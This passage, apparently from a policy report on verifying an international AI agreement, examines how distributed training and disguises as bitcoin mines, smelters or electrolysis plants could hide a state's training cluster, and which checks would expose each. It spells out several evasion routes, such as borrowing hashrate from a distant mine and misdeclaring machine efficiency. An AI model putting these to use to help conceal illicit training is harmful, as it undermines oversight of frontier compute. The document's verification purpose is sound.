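Companies have their own reasons to improve these methods, such as coping with hardware failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a method that lets each group of chips train at its own pace while a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. A broken chip then stops one group rather than the whole run. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, 16 independent groups kept 86% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 40% for a single synchronised group. ZDNet Korea's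 *[AI는 지금] 구글, 학습·추론 모두 효율로 승부…AI 인프라 판 흔든다* reports that Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States this way. An agreement on AI would have to deal with a technique that the industry is developing anyway.

Avraham and colleagues relied least on good hardware. They trained Pluralis-8B for 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer graphics chips. Each machine held only part of the model and exchanged compressed results with others over the internet. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

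In *Distributed and decentralised training* (2025), Kryś, Sharma and Egan distinguish training across several clusters from training that pools volunteers' chips. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B used volunteers' chips, whereas a cheating state would train across its clusters. It could choose identical machines and reliable links, so it should find training easier than these projects did. But both projects were very small. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of what Llama 3.1 405B needed, and nobody has published a frontier-scale run over slow links.

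### What slow links change at a disguised site

All of these methods remove traffic between groups of chips. Within each of Covenant's groups, eight B200s still exchanged data over Nvidia's fast internal links, and Google's groups were much larger. A state that trained this way inside a supposed mine could do without most of the fibre and the rows of fast switches, and it might accept the lost efficiency. It would still need AI servers, though, and an inspector who got into the building would recognise them at once and could disprove the cover story without examining the network.

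The loss matters more at sites that have a legitimate reason to hold AI chips. If a state says that a cloud region only runs finished models for customers, the lack of a network between racks used to be good evidence for that claim. It is now much weaker evidence, and a verifier would have to check what the declared network carries.

Training in independent groups would also weaken the rhythm in the site's power draw, because the groups would not compute and wait at the same time. If a site with 75,000 H100s ran as 16 groups with unrelated timing, the combined swing would fall to about a quarter of its full size (√16 ÷ 16). At a 100 MW site, that would still be roughly 5 to 12 MW. A fast meter could detect a swing of that size, but it would appear as up to 16 faint rhythms instead of one strong one.

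An operator could therefore do without a fast network between racks more easily than hide one. Finding one in a supposed bitcoin mine or smelter would be nearly conclusive evidence of AI training, but a verifier can conclude little from not finding one.

### Redefining a cluster

Some proposed rules use the network to define a cluster. A US reporting rule proposed in 2024 covered very large clusters with links faster than 300 Gbit/s. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require states to register every "covered chip cluster". The term originally meant any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as networked if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are connected to work on the same job.

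MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (9 April 2026), by a member of its Technical Governance Team, explains the choice of 25 Gbit/s. That speed is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. The team had assumed that training over home connections was too slow to be practical.

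With low-communication training, many small groups of chips, each below 16 H100-equivalents, could train one model over ordinary internet links. The last part of the definition already forbids this, but inspectors who found one group would have trouble proving that it belonged to a larger operation.

The April post summarised a report that was published on 28 May as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Rahman built a simulator from published experiments and assumed that each group had at most 16 H100-equivalents, a 100 Mbit/s connection and about two years to train.

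| Target | Groups needed | Hardware cost | Efficiency after communication losses | Equivalent well-planned run in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last column is lower at the larger scales because each group has too little memory to train a model large enough for the available compute, and extra training on a small model brings diminishing returns. Rahman concludes that such networks could produce models as capable as current frontier models, but the simulator's figures only partly support this. The $3.8 billion network would match a conventional run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about a third of the estimate for GPT-5. A model trained at that scale today would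 be more capable than GPT-4 was because algorithms have improved.

The figures are also extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main losses to experiments on models of up to 16 billion parameters with up to 16 copies, but the largest simulated networks have thousands of groups. Rahman considers the finding that distributed training can cross the legal thresholds robust, but the exact numbers above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

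MIRI responded by adding memory to the definition. A cluster now also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a group of them could hold a much larger model without exceeding the original limit. The new limit cuts the largest model an unregistered group could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

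In April, MIRI said the change would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many groups. The full report keeps the fivefold figure but puts the extra cost at roughly 50% for a 10^25 FLOP model. The memory limit would add no cost at 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP, because the cheapest arrangements that Rahman found for those scales already stay within 1,280 GB per group.

The April post also argued that an evader would need tens of thousands of groups, that technicians would visit each one, and that some of them would talk. The largest network in the May report has 4,706 groups, and one that matched GPT-4's compute before the allowance for model size would need only 101. These lower numbers weaken the argument when the violation is moderate, although the memory limit would raise some of them.

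Restricting the links looks unpromising. Researchers quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) call the value of limits on chip networking "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now manage with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Rahman's simulation also suggests that such limits would do little. Reaching 10^25 FLOP costs $13 million with 1 Gbit/s connections and $31 million with 100 Mbit/s, but $2.8 billion with 10 Mbit/s, which is slower than most home connections. Monitoring internet traffic would do little either, because the training updates are encrypted and no larger than ordinary household traffic.

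Rahman prefers chip registries, whistleblower programs, the memory limit and challenge inspections, and expects them to work together. Rahman rates the registry and whistleblower programs as highly effective against private companies. Against a state, Rahman rates no measure above medium and rates whistleblower programs as low.

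## Presenting the site as a bitcoin mine

Even if a state leaves out the fast network inside a supposed bitcoin mine, it still has to account for the coins the mine should be producing, which a verifier can check in bitcoin's public ledger.

### How mining works

Bitcoin's payment record is a chain of blocks, each holding a batch of transactions. To add a block, a miner has to find a number that, when scrambled together with the block's data, gives a result below a set target. The only way to find one is to guess, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) compares the guesses to lottery tickets. The first miner to find one receives 3.125 new bitcoin plus the fees on the transactions. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software adjusts the target so that a block arrives every ten minutes on average, or 144 a day, however many machines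 are guessing. A miner's hashrate is the number of guesses it makes per second.

### Why the cover is attractive

Bitcoin mines have many of the features a state would want in a disguise. They draw a lot of power and often occupy plain sheds that are quick to build. Owners put them wherever electricity is cheap, often far from a city. Many owners also avoid attention for reasons unrelated to AI, such as tax, local complaints about noise, or a ban on mining.

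A government-owned mine would not look strange either. VanEck's *Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) calls state-run miners the natural successors to American companies that are leaving the business, though VanEck is an investment firm that holds bitcoin. Bhutan's government still had 3,119 bitcoin in May 2026, according to the news site Atlas21.

The cover would work better for some states than others. China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, so it could hardly declare a 100 MW mine without first changing its policy. The United States and Russia have the most mining and could declare one without surprising anybody.

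A bitcoin mine is a less plausible cover when mining is unprofitable. *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 bitcoin's price was about $58,000, roughly a quarter below miners' estimated average cost of producing a bitcoin, and that miners were switching off older machines. A large new mine built that autumn would have needed very cheap power or an owner who did not care about profit.

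### Real mines that now run AI

Companies are openly turning mines into AI data centers. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, counts about 2,700 MW that 11 publicly traded miners have committed to AI, enough to support 10 to 16% of the bitcoin network's hashrate. The miners can't reuse their machines for AI, so they offer electricity, cooling, buildings and a grid connection that a newcomer might wait three to five years to get. Some lease a powered building to an AI company that brings its own servers, while others buy AI chips and rent out computing.

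Atlas21's *Bitdeer* (2026) describes one such conversion at an existing site in Tydal, Norway, which is to house Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality* reports that the American company Core Scientific has cut its mining fleet by almost half and plans to stop mining by the end of 2026.

These conversions are legal and public, but they show that a mine can host AI once its owner upgrades the cooling and power supply. A state could therefore run a real mine for several years and then replace the mining machines with AI hardware. Satellite images, electricity bills and blockchain records from before the switch would all support the cover story. Wu notes that no public source tracks how much mining capacity has moved to AI, so a verifier can't look up which mines have converted. However, a converted mine's hashrate should fall when its mining machines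 leave, and the owner has to replace that hashrate somehow to keep claiming to be a miner.

### What a 100 MW mine should produce

A mining machine's efficiency is the energy it needs for a trillion guesses, measured in joules per terahash (J/TH). Dividing a site's power by this figure gives its hashrate. For a 100 MW site with machines that need 17 J/TH, ignoring the few per cent of power that goes to fans and transformers:

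100,000,000 W ÷ 17 J/TH = 5.9 million TH/s = 5.9 EH/s

One EH/s is 10^18 guesses per second. The whole network makes about 1,000 EH/s, so the site has 0.59% of it and should find:

0.0059 × 144 × 30 ≈ 25 blocks in 30 days

The number of blocks a mine finds each month varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number. With 25 blocks expected, the standard deviation is 5, so a real mine would find between 20 and 30 in about two months out of three.

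The network's hashrate is an estimate, and the number of blocks per day varies. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports 154.9 blocks a day in the second half of November 2026, up from 130.8 in the previous two weeks. The verifier can avoid both problems by using the difficulty, which the network publishes exactly. Finding a block takes difficulty × 2^32 guesses on average. At the difficulty set on 27 November, 145.09 trillion, that is 6.2 × 10^23 guesses, so the site should find a block about every 29 hours, or 24.5 in 30 days.

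The result depends heavily on which machines the site has. The revenue figures below assume daily earnings of $25.7 per PH/s (a thousandth of an EH/s), which CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* gives for the end of November.

| Machines | Efficiency (J/TH) | Hashrate from 100 MW (EH/s) | Expected blocks in 30 days | Revenue per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest flagship models | 10 | 10.0 | 43 | $107 |
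| Bitmain S21 Pro | 15 | 6.7 | 29 | $71 |
| Worked example | 17 | 5.9 | 25 | $63 |
| Average machine in June 2024 | 28.2 | 3.5 | 15 | $38 |
| Old models still in use in 2025 | 38 | 2.6 | 11 | $28 |

CoinTurk's *Bitcoin ağ gücü 1 ZH seviyesine çıkarak yeniden yükselişe geçti* (2026) gives an efficiency of 9 to 12 J/TH for the newest mining machines, and the 2024 average is from Cambridge Judge Business School. Power alone leaves a fourfold range of plausible output, so a state's declaration should include the models and numbers of its machines as well as the site's power.

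### Counting blocks and counting shares

If the site used only half its power for mining and the other 50 MW for about 37,500 H100s, it should find 12 or 13 blocks a month instead of 25. A verifier that raised an alarm at 13 blocks or fewer would wrongly accuse an honest mine in about 0.6% of months and catch the cheating site in 63%. If the verifier instead counted blocks over two months and raised an alarm at 33 or fewer, it would catch the cheating site 95% of the time, with a similar risk of a false alarm.

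That is slow compared with training. At half their peak speed, 37,500 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about six days and 10^26 FLOP in two months. If the site gave only a fifth of its power to AI, enough for 15,000 H100s, the verifier would need more than a year of blocks to be equally confident. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on only slightly more than 15,000 H100s.

Block counts also work only for a miner who operates alone. Nearly all miners join a mining pool, a group that combines its hashrate and divides the bitcoin, because this gives them a steadier income. Each block then carries the pool's name, and the ledger does not identify which member found it.

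Pools keep much better records, however. Cambridge Judge Business School explains that a pool gives its members easier versions of the real puzzle. Each solution, called a share, is evidence that the member has done a certain amount of guessing. If each of the 28,000 machines in a 100 MW mine sent a share every ten seconds, the pool would receive about 168,000 shares a minute, give or take about 400. A site mining with half its power would send about 84,000, so one minute of records would reveal a difference that takes two months to detect from blocks.

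Anyone can check a share by repeating one calculation. Each share includes a reference to the latest block, so the site could not have prepared it weeks in advance. If the pool gave the verifier the shares rather than a monthly total, the verifier would not have to trust the pool's arithmetic. The verifier could tell from the shares when somebody did the work, but not where.

### Following the money

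Every block begins with a coinbase transaction, which creates new bitcoin and sends it to addresses the miner or pool chooses. If the site mines alone, the verifier can read its income from these transactions. If it belongs to a pool, the coinbase pays the pool, which later pays the site. The owner would have to tell the verifier its addresses and how the pool calculates its payments.

Some pools pay a fixed rate for every share, so a member's income hardly depends on luck. At the rate in late November, a 5.9 EH/s site would receive about 2.6 bitcoin a day, or 77 in 30 days, worth $4.5 million before the pool's fee. Other pools divide only the bitcoin they find, so a member's income rises and falls with the pool's luck. The verifier has to know which kind of pool the site uses before treating a poor month as suspicious.

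The owner's electricity bill is another check. At $50 per megawatt-hour, 100 MW costs $3.6 million for 30 days, which leaves $0.9 million for staff, repairs and the machines themselves. If the machines cost $112 million, as assumed earlier, the owner would need about ten years to recover the investment, longer than the machines would stay competitive. At $20 per megawatt-hour, it would take about three years. A verifier could reasonably ask why anyone would build a new mine that paid $50 for power in these conditions.

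Operating at a loss is weak evidence on its own that a bitcoin mine is a disguise. Many miners were losing money in November 2026, and a government may run a mine to use surplus hydropower or to obtain bitcoin without buying it abroad.

Payments are also the easiest part of the cover story to fake. A state could buy 77 bitcoin a month on an exchange, send them to the site's addresses and later sell them, so the only costs would be trading fees and the risk of a fall in price. The verifier should therefore trace each payment back to a pool and compare it with the shares the site submitted for it.

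### Asking the site to change its hashrate

The verifier could also reserve the right to make the site change its hashrate at a time the verifier chooses. Suppose the claimed mine has ten buildings of 10 MW, each with its own meter. The verifier picks one building without warning, and the operator has to switch off the other nine for ten minutes. The remaining building should still draw 10 MW and produce shares worth 0.59 EH/s. Its 2,800 machines would send about 168,000 shares in that time, enough to measure the hashrate to within 1%.

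Leaving only one building on is a better test than switching one off. An operator can always lower its apparent hashrate by discarding shares, so a drop on request proves little. But it can't produce shares without doing the work, so a building full of AI servers would draw its 10 MW and submit no shares.

The test would cost an honest miner about $950 in bitcoin, which the verifier could refund. That is the value of the 15 megawatt-hours of mining lost by switching off 90 MW for ten minutes. Miners already shut down for grid operators, so the request would be familiar. If a training cluster were spread across all ten buildings, the test would stop the run and force the operator to restart it from a checkpoint.

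If the AI servers share a building with enough mining machines, a building-level meter would no longer distinguish between them. The verifier would then have to meter individual transformers or compare the building's hashrate with the number and models of mining machines declared for it.

### Ways around the checks

The most serious weakness is that the hashrate can come from somewhere else. Members of a pool can redirect their machines almost instantly, so a mine in another country could send its shares to the disguised site's account. Shares use so little bandwidth that the operator could even route them through the site's own internet connection. During the test described above, the distant mine could supply exactly what the chosen building should produce. The extra delay would be about 10 milliseconds per 1,000 kilometres, probably too little to notice among the ordinary delays of mining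 machines.

A state that built the second mine itself would pay about $112 million for mining machines, about 4% of the $2.5 billion cost of the AI servers. It would then have two 100 MW sites to explain, but the second would be a real mine, and its bitcoin would cover some or all of its running costs.

Renting hashrate would be cheaper still. Anyone can buy it on marketplaces such as NiceHash and direct it to a pool account. If sellers charged 5% more than the expected mining revenue, the state would pay about $4.7 million a month for 5.9 EH/s and earn back $4.5 million, a loss of roughly $230,000 a month. But it would have to rent more than half a per cent of the world's hashrate continuously, and the marketplace and its larger sellers would know about the orders. A single interruption could leave the site with no shares to show on the day the verifier asked for them.

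Forged pool records can be exposed because the pool would find fewer blocks than its claimed hashrate implies. A pool claiming 10% of the network's hashrate should find about 432 blocks a month, usually give or take 21. If 25 of those blocks were supposed to come from a site that was not mining, the shortfall would stand out only after most of a year. At a pool with 1% of the network, which should find about 43 blocks a month, the same shortfall would be obvious within a month. A state would therefore prefer a large pool, but the large ones have many other customers and several are foreign. Cambridge Judge Business School found that four pools had more than three quarters of the world's hashrate in late 2024. It also found signs that some apparently separate pools depend on another provider, so the company that a verifier approaches may not hold all the records.

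A pool might refuse to share its records, citing customers' privacy. That excuse is weak for a declared site, because the owner could give permission or switch to a more cooperative pool within minutes. An agreement could require the owner to do one or the other as a condition of declaring a mine.

A more convenient excuse is that the machines are old. The state could claim that its 100 MW of machines need 34 J/TH, while using 50 MW for 17 J/TH machines and 50 MW for AI chips. The hashrate would match what it had declared. The state would spend about $56 million on mining machines and have only half of the site's capacity for AI. On paper, the mine would also lose about $1.3 million a month if it paid $50 per megawatt-hour for power. Hashrate Index (2025) put the revenue of machines in the 25–38 J/TH class at $48 per megawatt-hour in December 2025, so claiming to run them was more believable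 then than a year later.

The same trick works with new machines. If the state declared 17 J/TH models but installed ones that need 10, it could produce the promised 5.9 EH/s with 59 MW and have 41 MW left for about 31,000 H100s. This version is more dangerous because the mine would look modern and modestly profitable. The verifier would have to check the models against purchase records, or measure one building at a time with the rest of the site switched off. Cambridge Judge Business School has used US import records of mining machines to check its estimates of the industry's electricity use, which suggests that such records are useful where a state publishes them honestly.

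A state might instead explain its graphics processors by claiming to mine another cryptocurrency that uses them. This excuse became much less plausible in September 2022, when Ethereum, by far the largest such currency, stopped using mining. The remaining ones also have public ledgers.

None of these methods is expensive compared with a frontier training cluster. Checking hashrate would catch a state that had made no effort to mine, and would force a more careful one to involve a pool, a marketplace or a second mine. A short visit could prove that the machines were inside the building, which a hashrate check could not.

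### What hidden mines suggest about detection

Evidence about hidden mining comes mainly from China, where miners have had to hide from their own government. These miners were trying to conceal the activity that a disguised AI site would pretend to carry out.

The Chinese government used its control over electricity to crack down on crypto mining in 2021. Hong Kong Free Press (2021) reported that power to all crypto mines in Sichuan was cut at midnight on a Sunday in June. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which uses location data from mining pools, put China's share of the world's hashrate at zero that July and August. The share jumped to 22.29% (30.5 EH/s) in September and was still 21.11% in January 2022.

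Nobody could have built 30.5 EH/s of capacity in a month. The Centre thinks it more likely that many miners had never stopped, and had spent the summer hiding their location with virtual private networks and other relays. At an assumed 50 J/TH for the machines of the time, that capacity would need about 1.5 GW. Miners had hidden it by using off-grid power and spreading their machines over many small sites, which is much harder to do with a training cluster. Relays still make location data unreliable. In 2022 the data showed 3.06% of the world's mining in Germany, although the Centre knew of no significant mines there.

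Hidden bitcoin mining has continued in China. TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) put the country's share of global hashrate at 14.05%, or about 145 EH/s, in late 2025. It said that industry sources pointed to the Xinjiang region, but that nobody had published the mines' locations. A 100 MW site posing as a mine would need only 4% of China's hashrate as cover, so China's government could supply a site abroad with shares from these hidden mines.

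Machine sales were clearer evidence of underground bitcoin mining in China than the miners' internet traffic was. Canaan, a large manufacturer of mining machines, made 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. The sales confirmed that the mines existed but didn't show where they were.

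Estimates of the whole network's hashrate are a poor way to notice one site. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, December 2025) reported industry claims that government inspections had taken up to 100 EH/s offline. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) later put the effect at about 20 EH/s. The early claim rested partly on a one-day fall of 8% in estimated hashrate. These estimates come from counting blocks, and the daily count of about 144 varies by about 12, or 8%, so chance alone could have produced the fall. A supposed mine with 0.6% of the network's hashrate could stop entirely without a noticeable change in these estimates.

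Provincial authorities had more success when they looked at internet traffic, helped by the lack of encryption in the usual protocol between miners and pools. Forkast reports that Jiangsu found 4,502 internet addresses communicating with mining pools and using 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That is 10.8 MW, or about 2.4 kW per address, which is less than one modern mining machine draws. The province also found a combined hashrate of just over 10 PH/s, which would need only 0.5 MW even at 50 J/TH. If the figures are right, most of the electricity must have gone to mining other currencies. A verifier would make the same check at a supposed mine, dividing its power by its hashrate.

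Fortune (2021) reported that about a fifth of Jiangsu's addresses belonged to public institutions. CoinGeek reported that officials in neighbouring Zhejiang narrowed 4,699 suspicious addresses to 184 at 77 public bodies and inspected more than 20 of them in person. Traffic alone could not show who was responsible. Forkast reports that 34 state-owned organisations had mined deliberately, while 32 had computers that others had infected with mining software.

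These authorities controlled the power companies and internet providers and could enter the buildings. A foreign verifier would have none of those powers without an agreement, but the verifier of a declared mine already knows the address and only needs to find out whether mining takes place there. Jiangsu also banned miners from operating in the name of data centers, so people there had evidently tried the reverse, disguising mines as ordinary computing sites.

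There is no publicly known case of anyone using a bitcoin mine as cover for AI training. The closest cases involved other suspicions. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a Chinese-owned company, to sell the land under its mine in Wyoming, less than a mile from a base that stores nuclear missiles. The government feared that the equipment could be used for spying (Rowe, 2024, *President Biden just shut down a Chinese crypto miner in Wyoming*). The committee that reviews foreign investments had received no notice of the 2022 purchase and learned of the mine from a tip. The *New York Times* traced the tip to Microsoft, which operates a data center nearby.

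## Presenting the site as a smelter, electrolysis plant or steelworks

Heavy industry is worth considering as a cover because it is one of the few civilian activities that draw hundreds of megawatts day and night. A large plant also has its own substation and high-voltage lines, and sometimes its own power station. But its output is harder to fake than a bitcoin mine's. A state could use an exchange to buy the bitcoin that a fake mine should have earned, whereas a large plant's metal or chemicals weigh hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year and have to leave by ship, train, lorry or pipe.

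In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the transmission lines of aluminium smelters and desalination plants, whose power needs are comparable to those of a large data center. A state could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible to satellites. They suggest inspecting any site that uses an anomalous amount of power, which might mean visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data center.

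In the United States, a verifier could quickly visit every primary smelter (one that makes new metal rather than melting scrap). Fastmarkets' *Century Aluminum to build green aluminium smelter in the US* counted only four after a plant in Missouri stopped work. China makes more than half of the world's aluminium and probably has around a hundred. Heavy power use is normal at a declared smelter, so a verifier who can't visit them all has to compare each one's power use with its metal output.

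### How a smelter works

Refineries extract alumina, a white powder of aluminium oxide, from bauxite ore, and ship it to the smelter. Machines there drop the alumina into large steel cells, or pots, which hold a molten fluoride salt at about 960 °C. The alumina dissolves in it. Blocks of carbon called anodes hang in the salt, and a strong direct current flows from them to the carbon lining at the bottom of the cell. The current splits the alumina into aluminium and oxygen:

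2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Al + 3 CO₂

The liquid metal sinks to the bottom, and workers siphon it off every day or two and cast it. The oxygen reacts with the carbon anodes, which last about four weeks.

Each cell needs only about 4 volts, but hundreds of thousands of amperes. Smelters therefore connect hundreds of cells in a row, called a potline, so that the same current passes through all of them. The amount of metal follows from the current:

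metal in kg per day = 8.05 × current in thousands of amperes × number of cells × current efficiency

Current efficiency is the share of the current that produces metal, typically around 94%. At that efficiency, a line of 280 cells running at 400,000 amperes makes about 850 tonnes a day and draws about 475 MW. Fans, ovens and casting bring the whole plant to about 500 MW.

### What a 500 MW smelter should take in and give out

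A plant of this size uses about 14 MWh for each tonne of metal, so in a year it should make:

500 MW × 8,760 hours ÷ 14 MWh = 313,000 tonnes

The other quantities follow from that figure. The amounts per tonne are typical of a modern plant, and older ones use and emit more.

| Material | Per tonne of metal | Per year | Where a verifier could look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alumina in | 1.92 t | 600,000 t | Ships, trains, trade statistics |
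| Anode carbon consumed | 0.42 t | 130,000 t | Purchases of coke and pitch, or of finished anodes |
| Metal out | 1 t | 313,000 t | Lorries, trains, customers, trade statistics |
| Carbon dioxide | 1.5 t | 470,000 t | Measurements at the stack |
| Spent cell linings | 22 kg | 7,000 t | Hazardous-waste records |
| Fluorides that escape the filters | 0.5 kg | 160 t | Grass and leaves downwind |
| Carbon tetrafluoride | 0.04 kg | 13 t | Air samples |

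The alumina for a 500 MW aluminium smelter would fill a 50,000-tonne ship every month, and large merchant ships broadcast their positions. If the alumina came by rail, it would fill about 16 wagons a day, each carrying 100 tonnes. The finished aluminium would fill 34 lorries a day. A training cluster using the same power might hold 375,000 H100s, but it would need little freight after the servers arrived.

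Trade figures are most useful in a country with few smelters. If it has one smelter and no alumina refinery, it should import about 1.9 tonnes of alumina for each tonne of metal it produces, and the exporting countries keep their own records of the shipments. In the United States, a real 500 MW smelter would make more metal than all of Alcoa's American plants combined, which produce about 300,000 tonnes a year according to MarketBeat's *Alcoa Targets 2027 Deal Close, $900 Million in Synergies and Debt Reduction*. In China, it would account for about 0.7% of national output, too little to stand out, and China refines its own alumina.

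A determined state could ship real materials in and out. At an assumed $3,000 a tonne, it would have to buy $940 million of aluminium a year, though it would recover most of that by reselling the metal. It would also have to store the alumina, a year's supply of which would cover six hectares to a depth of ten metres, or send it away again, which would double the traffic. Buyers, dockers and train crews would handle shipments that made no commercial sense.

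### Gases and heat

Carbon dioxide is poor evidence of whether a site is a smelter. The smelter's 470,000 tonnes a year are near or below what today's satellites can detect. If the site burned gas to generate its 500 MW, the power station would emit more than three times as much, whether the power went to smelting cells or to chips.

Carbon tetrafluoride is more distinctive. It forms when a cell runs short of alumina, which makes the voltage jump and the fluoride salt react with the anode. Aluminium smelting and chip manufacturing are its main sources. The gas lasts for tens of thousands of years, so the whole atmosphere contains about 90 parts per trillion of it, and laboratories can measure differences of less than one. A standard estimate of the extra gas in the middle of the plume is:

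concentration = emission rate ÷ (π × wind speed × plume width × plume height)

The plant emits 13 tonnes a year, or 0.41 grams a second. In a wind of 5 metres a second, the plume would be about 570 metres wide and 150 metres high (both as standard deviations) 10 kilometres away. It would add roughly 80 parts per trillion there, nearly doubling the background. At 100 kilometres it would add about 6 parts per trillion, which would still be measurable if no other smelter stood upwind. The emissions come in bursts, so a verifier would need weeks of samples.

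If the samples never contained extra carbon tetrafluoride, the cells were almost certainly not running. Finding extra gas would be weaker evidence that they were running, because chip factories buy it in cylinders and a state could release 13 tonnes a year on purpose.

Fluorides would be harder to imitate. Grass and pine needles near a smelter absorb them from the air, and regulators have long tested nearby pasture because the fluoride harms cattle. An inspector could test plants outside the fence. New growth would be the best sample, since the soil around a closed smelter may stay contaminated for decades.

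About 5.6 of the 14 MWh used to make a tonne of aluminium from alumina and carbon is stored in the metal, so a 500 MW smelter gives off only about 300 MW of heat. A training cluster of the same power gives off all 500 MW. Estimates based on cooling equipment can be wrong by a factor of two, so total heat alone would not distinguish the two. But most of a smelter's heat rises from the cells and leaves through vents along the roofs of buildings that can be a kilometre long, so a thermal image should show a warm strip along each roof. A smelter also has no use for long rows of chillers or dry coolers.

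### Hydrogen, chlorine and steel

An electrolysis plant splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, using 50 to 55 kWh for each kilogram of hydrogen. At 500 MW it would make 80,000 to 88,000 tonnes of hydrogen a year and release about 670,000 tonnes of oxygen, which would mix unnoticed into the air. It would need about 750,000 tonnes of water a year, or 24 litres a second, which a small pipe could carry. Neither the water nor the gases would need to move by ship or train.

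The hydrogen would need a customer. Output would be about 230 tonnes a day, too much to store in ordinary tanks for long, so the plant would normally stand beside a refinery, an ammonia factory or a pipeline. If converted to ammonia, a year's hydrogen would yield about 470,000 tonnes, which would again require freight. Plants of this size are still rare, so a new one would attract the hydrogen industry's attention.

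Heat is a better test for a supposed electrolysis plant than for a supposed smelter. About three quarters of an electrolysis plant's electricity ends up as chemical energy in the hydrogen, so a 500 MW plant gives off only about 125 MW of heat. A training cluster drawing the same power would give off four times as much, a difference larger than the error in estimating heat by counting cooling units.

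Chlor-alkali plants pass a current through salt water to make chlorine and caustic soda, with some hydrogen as a by-product. They use about 2.5 MWh per tonne of chlorine. A 500 MW plant would take in 3 million tonnes of salt a year and would be one of the largest in the world. Chlorine is toxic and expensive to move, so most plants use it on site, often to make PVC. A training site disguised as a chlor-alkali plant would therefore need a chemical complex with its own products and customers.

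An arc-furnace steelworks uses about 0.5 MWh per tonne of steel. One that used 500 MW all year would melt about 9.6 million tonnes of scrap, or roughly 260 rail wagons a day. An ordinary works making 1 to 2 million tonnes of steel a year uses only 60 to 110 MW on average. At most sites, steelmaking is therefore a plausible explanation for about 100 MW.

The table ranks the four processes by the freight they would need at 500 MW.

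| Claimed process | Output per year | Goods moved in and out per year | Share of electricity that leaves as heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-furnace steel | 8.8 million t of steel | 18 million t | Nearly all |
| Chlor-alkali | 1.75 million t of chlorine, 2 million t of caustic soda | 6.7 million t | About 30% |
| Aluminium | 313,000 t of metal | 1 million t | About 60% |
| Hydrogen | About 83,000 t of hydrogen | 83,000 t, plus water by pipe | About 25% |

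Steelworks and chlorine plants move so much freight that a verifier could check either claim by watching the railway for a week. Aluminium smelters move less, but a verifier would still notice if the monthly ship didn't come. A hydrogen claim is the hardest to check by counting goods, so the verifier would have to measure heat or ask who uses the gas.

Desalination, Scher and colleagues' other example, is a poor cover above about 100 MW. A plant drawing 100 MW would produce about 690,000 cubic metres of fresh water a day at roughly 3.5 kWh per cubic metre, enough for more than three million people. A 500 MW plant would be several times larger than any in operation. A verifier could ask which city receives the water.

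### A real smelter with one line idle

A state could avoid many of these problems by using a working smelter and diverting only part of its power. Suppose a 500 MW plant has five lines of 100 MW each, and the operator shuts one down and gives its power to about 75,000 H100s. Ships still arrive, metal still leaves, and fluorides still build up in the grass. The plant makes about 62,600 fewer tonnes of metal a year and needs 120,000 fewer tonnes of alumina.

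The missing aluminium would be noticeable in national statistics only in a country with a small industry. It would equal about a fifth of Alcoa's US output but only 0.14% of China's total output, which is less than the usual uncertainty in such totals. A verifier would need the plant's own figures. A plant that used 500 MW and made only 250,000 tonnes a year would appear to need 17.5 MWh per tonne instead of 14.

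Differences in efficiency give a cheating operator some room. Alcoa's working smelter at Massena, New York, has a contract for 240 MW of power, according to Alcoa (2025). RTTNews' *Alcoa Secures 10-Year Renewable Energy Contract* gives its capacity as 130,000 tonnes a year. If the plant drew the full 240 MW to make that much, it would use 16.2 MWh for each tonne. That is no reason for suspicion, because the site has made aluminium since 1902, it has its own furnace for baking anodes, and the contract may cover more power than it uses. It does mean that a verifier would have to accept figures of about 16. An operator who really used 14 could then hide:

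500 MW × (1 − 14 ÷ 16) = 62.5 MW

That is enough for about 47,000 H100s.

The operator could also buy 62,600 tonnes of aluminium and claim to have made it. Smelters often buy scrap and other metal to melt in their casting shops, so about seven extra lorries a day would hardly stand out. The verifier should therefore count alumina as well as metal.

The best check is to measure the direct current supplied to each potline. It comes from rectifiers, which AI servers do not use. If the verifier metered each line's rectifiers and counted the working cells, the formula above would give the metal output to within a few per cent, whatever the operator claimed about efficiency. In the example, the rectifiers of a fully working plant would take 475 of the 500 MW, leaving 25 MW for everything else. With one line diverted, they would take 380 MW, and the operator would have to explain the other 120 MW.

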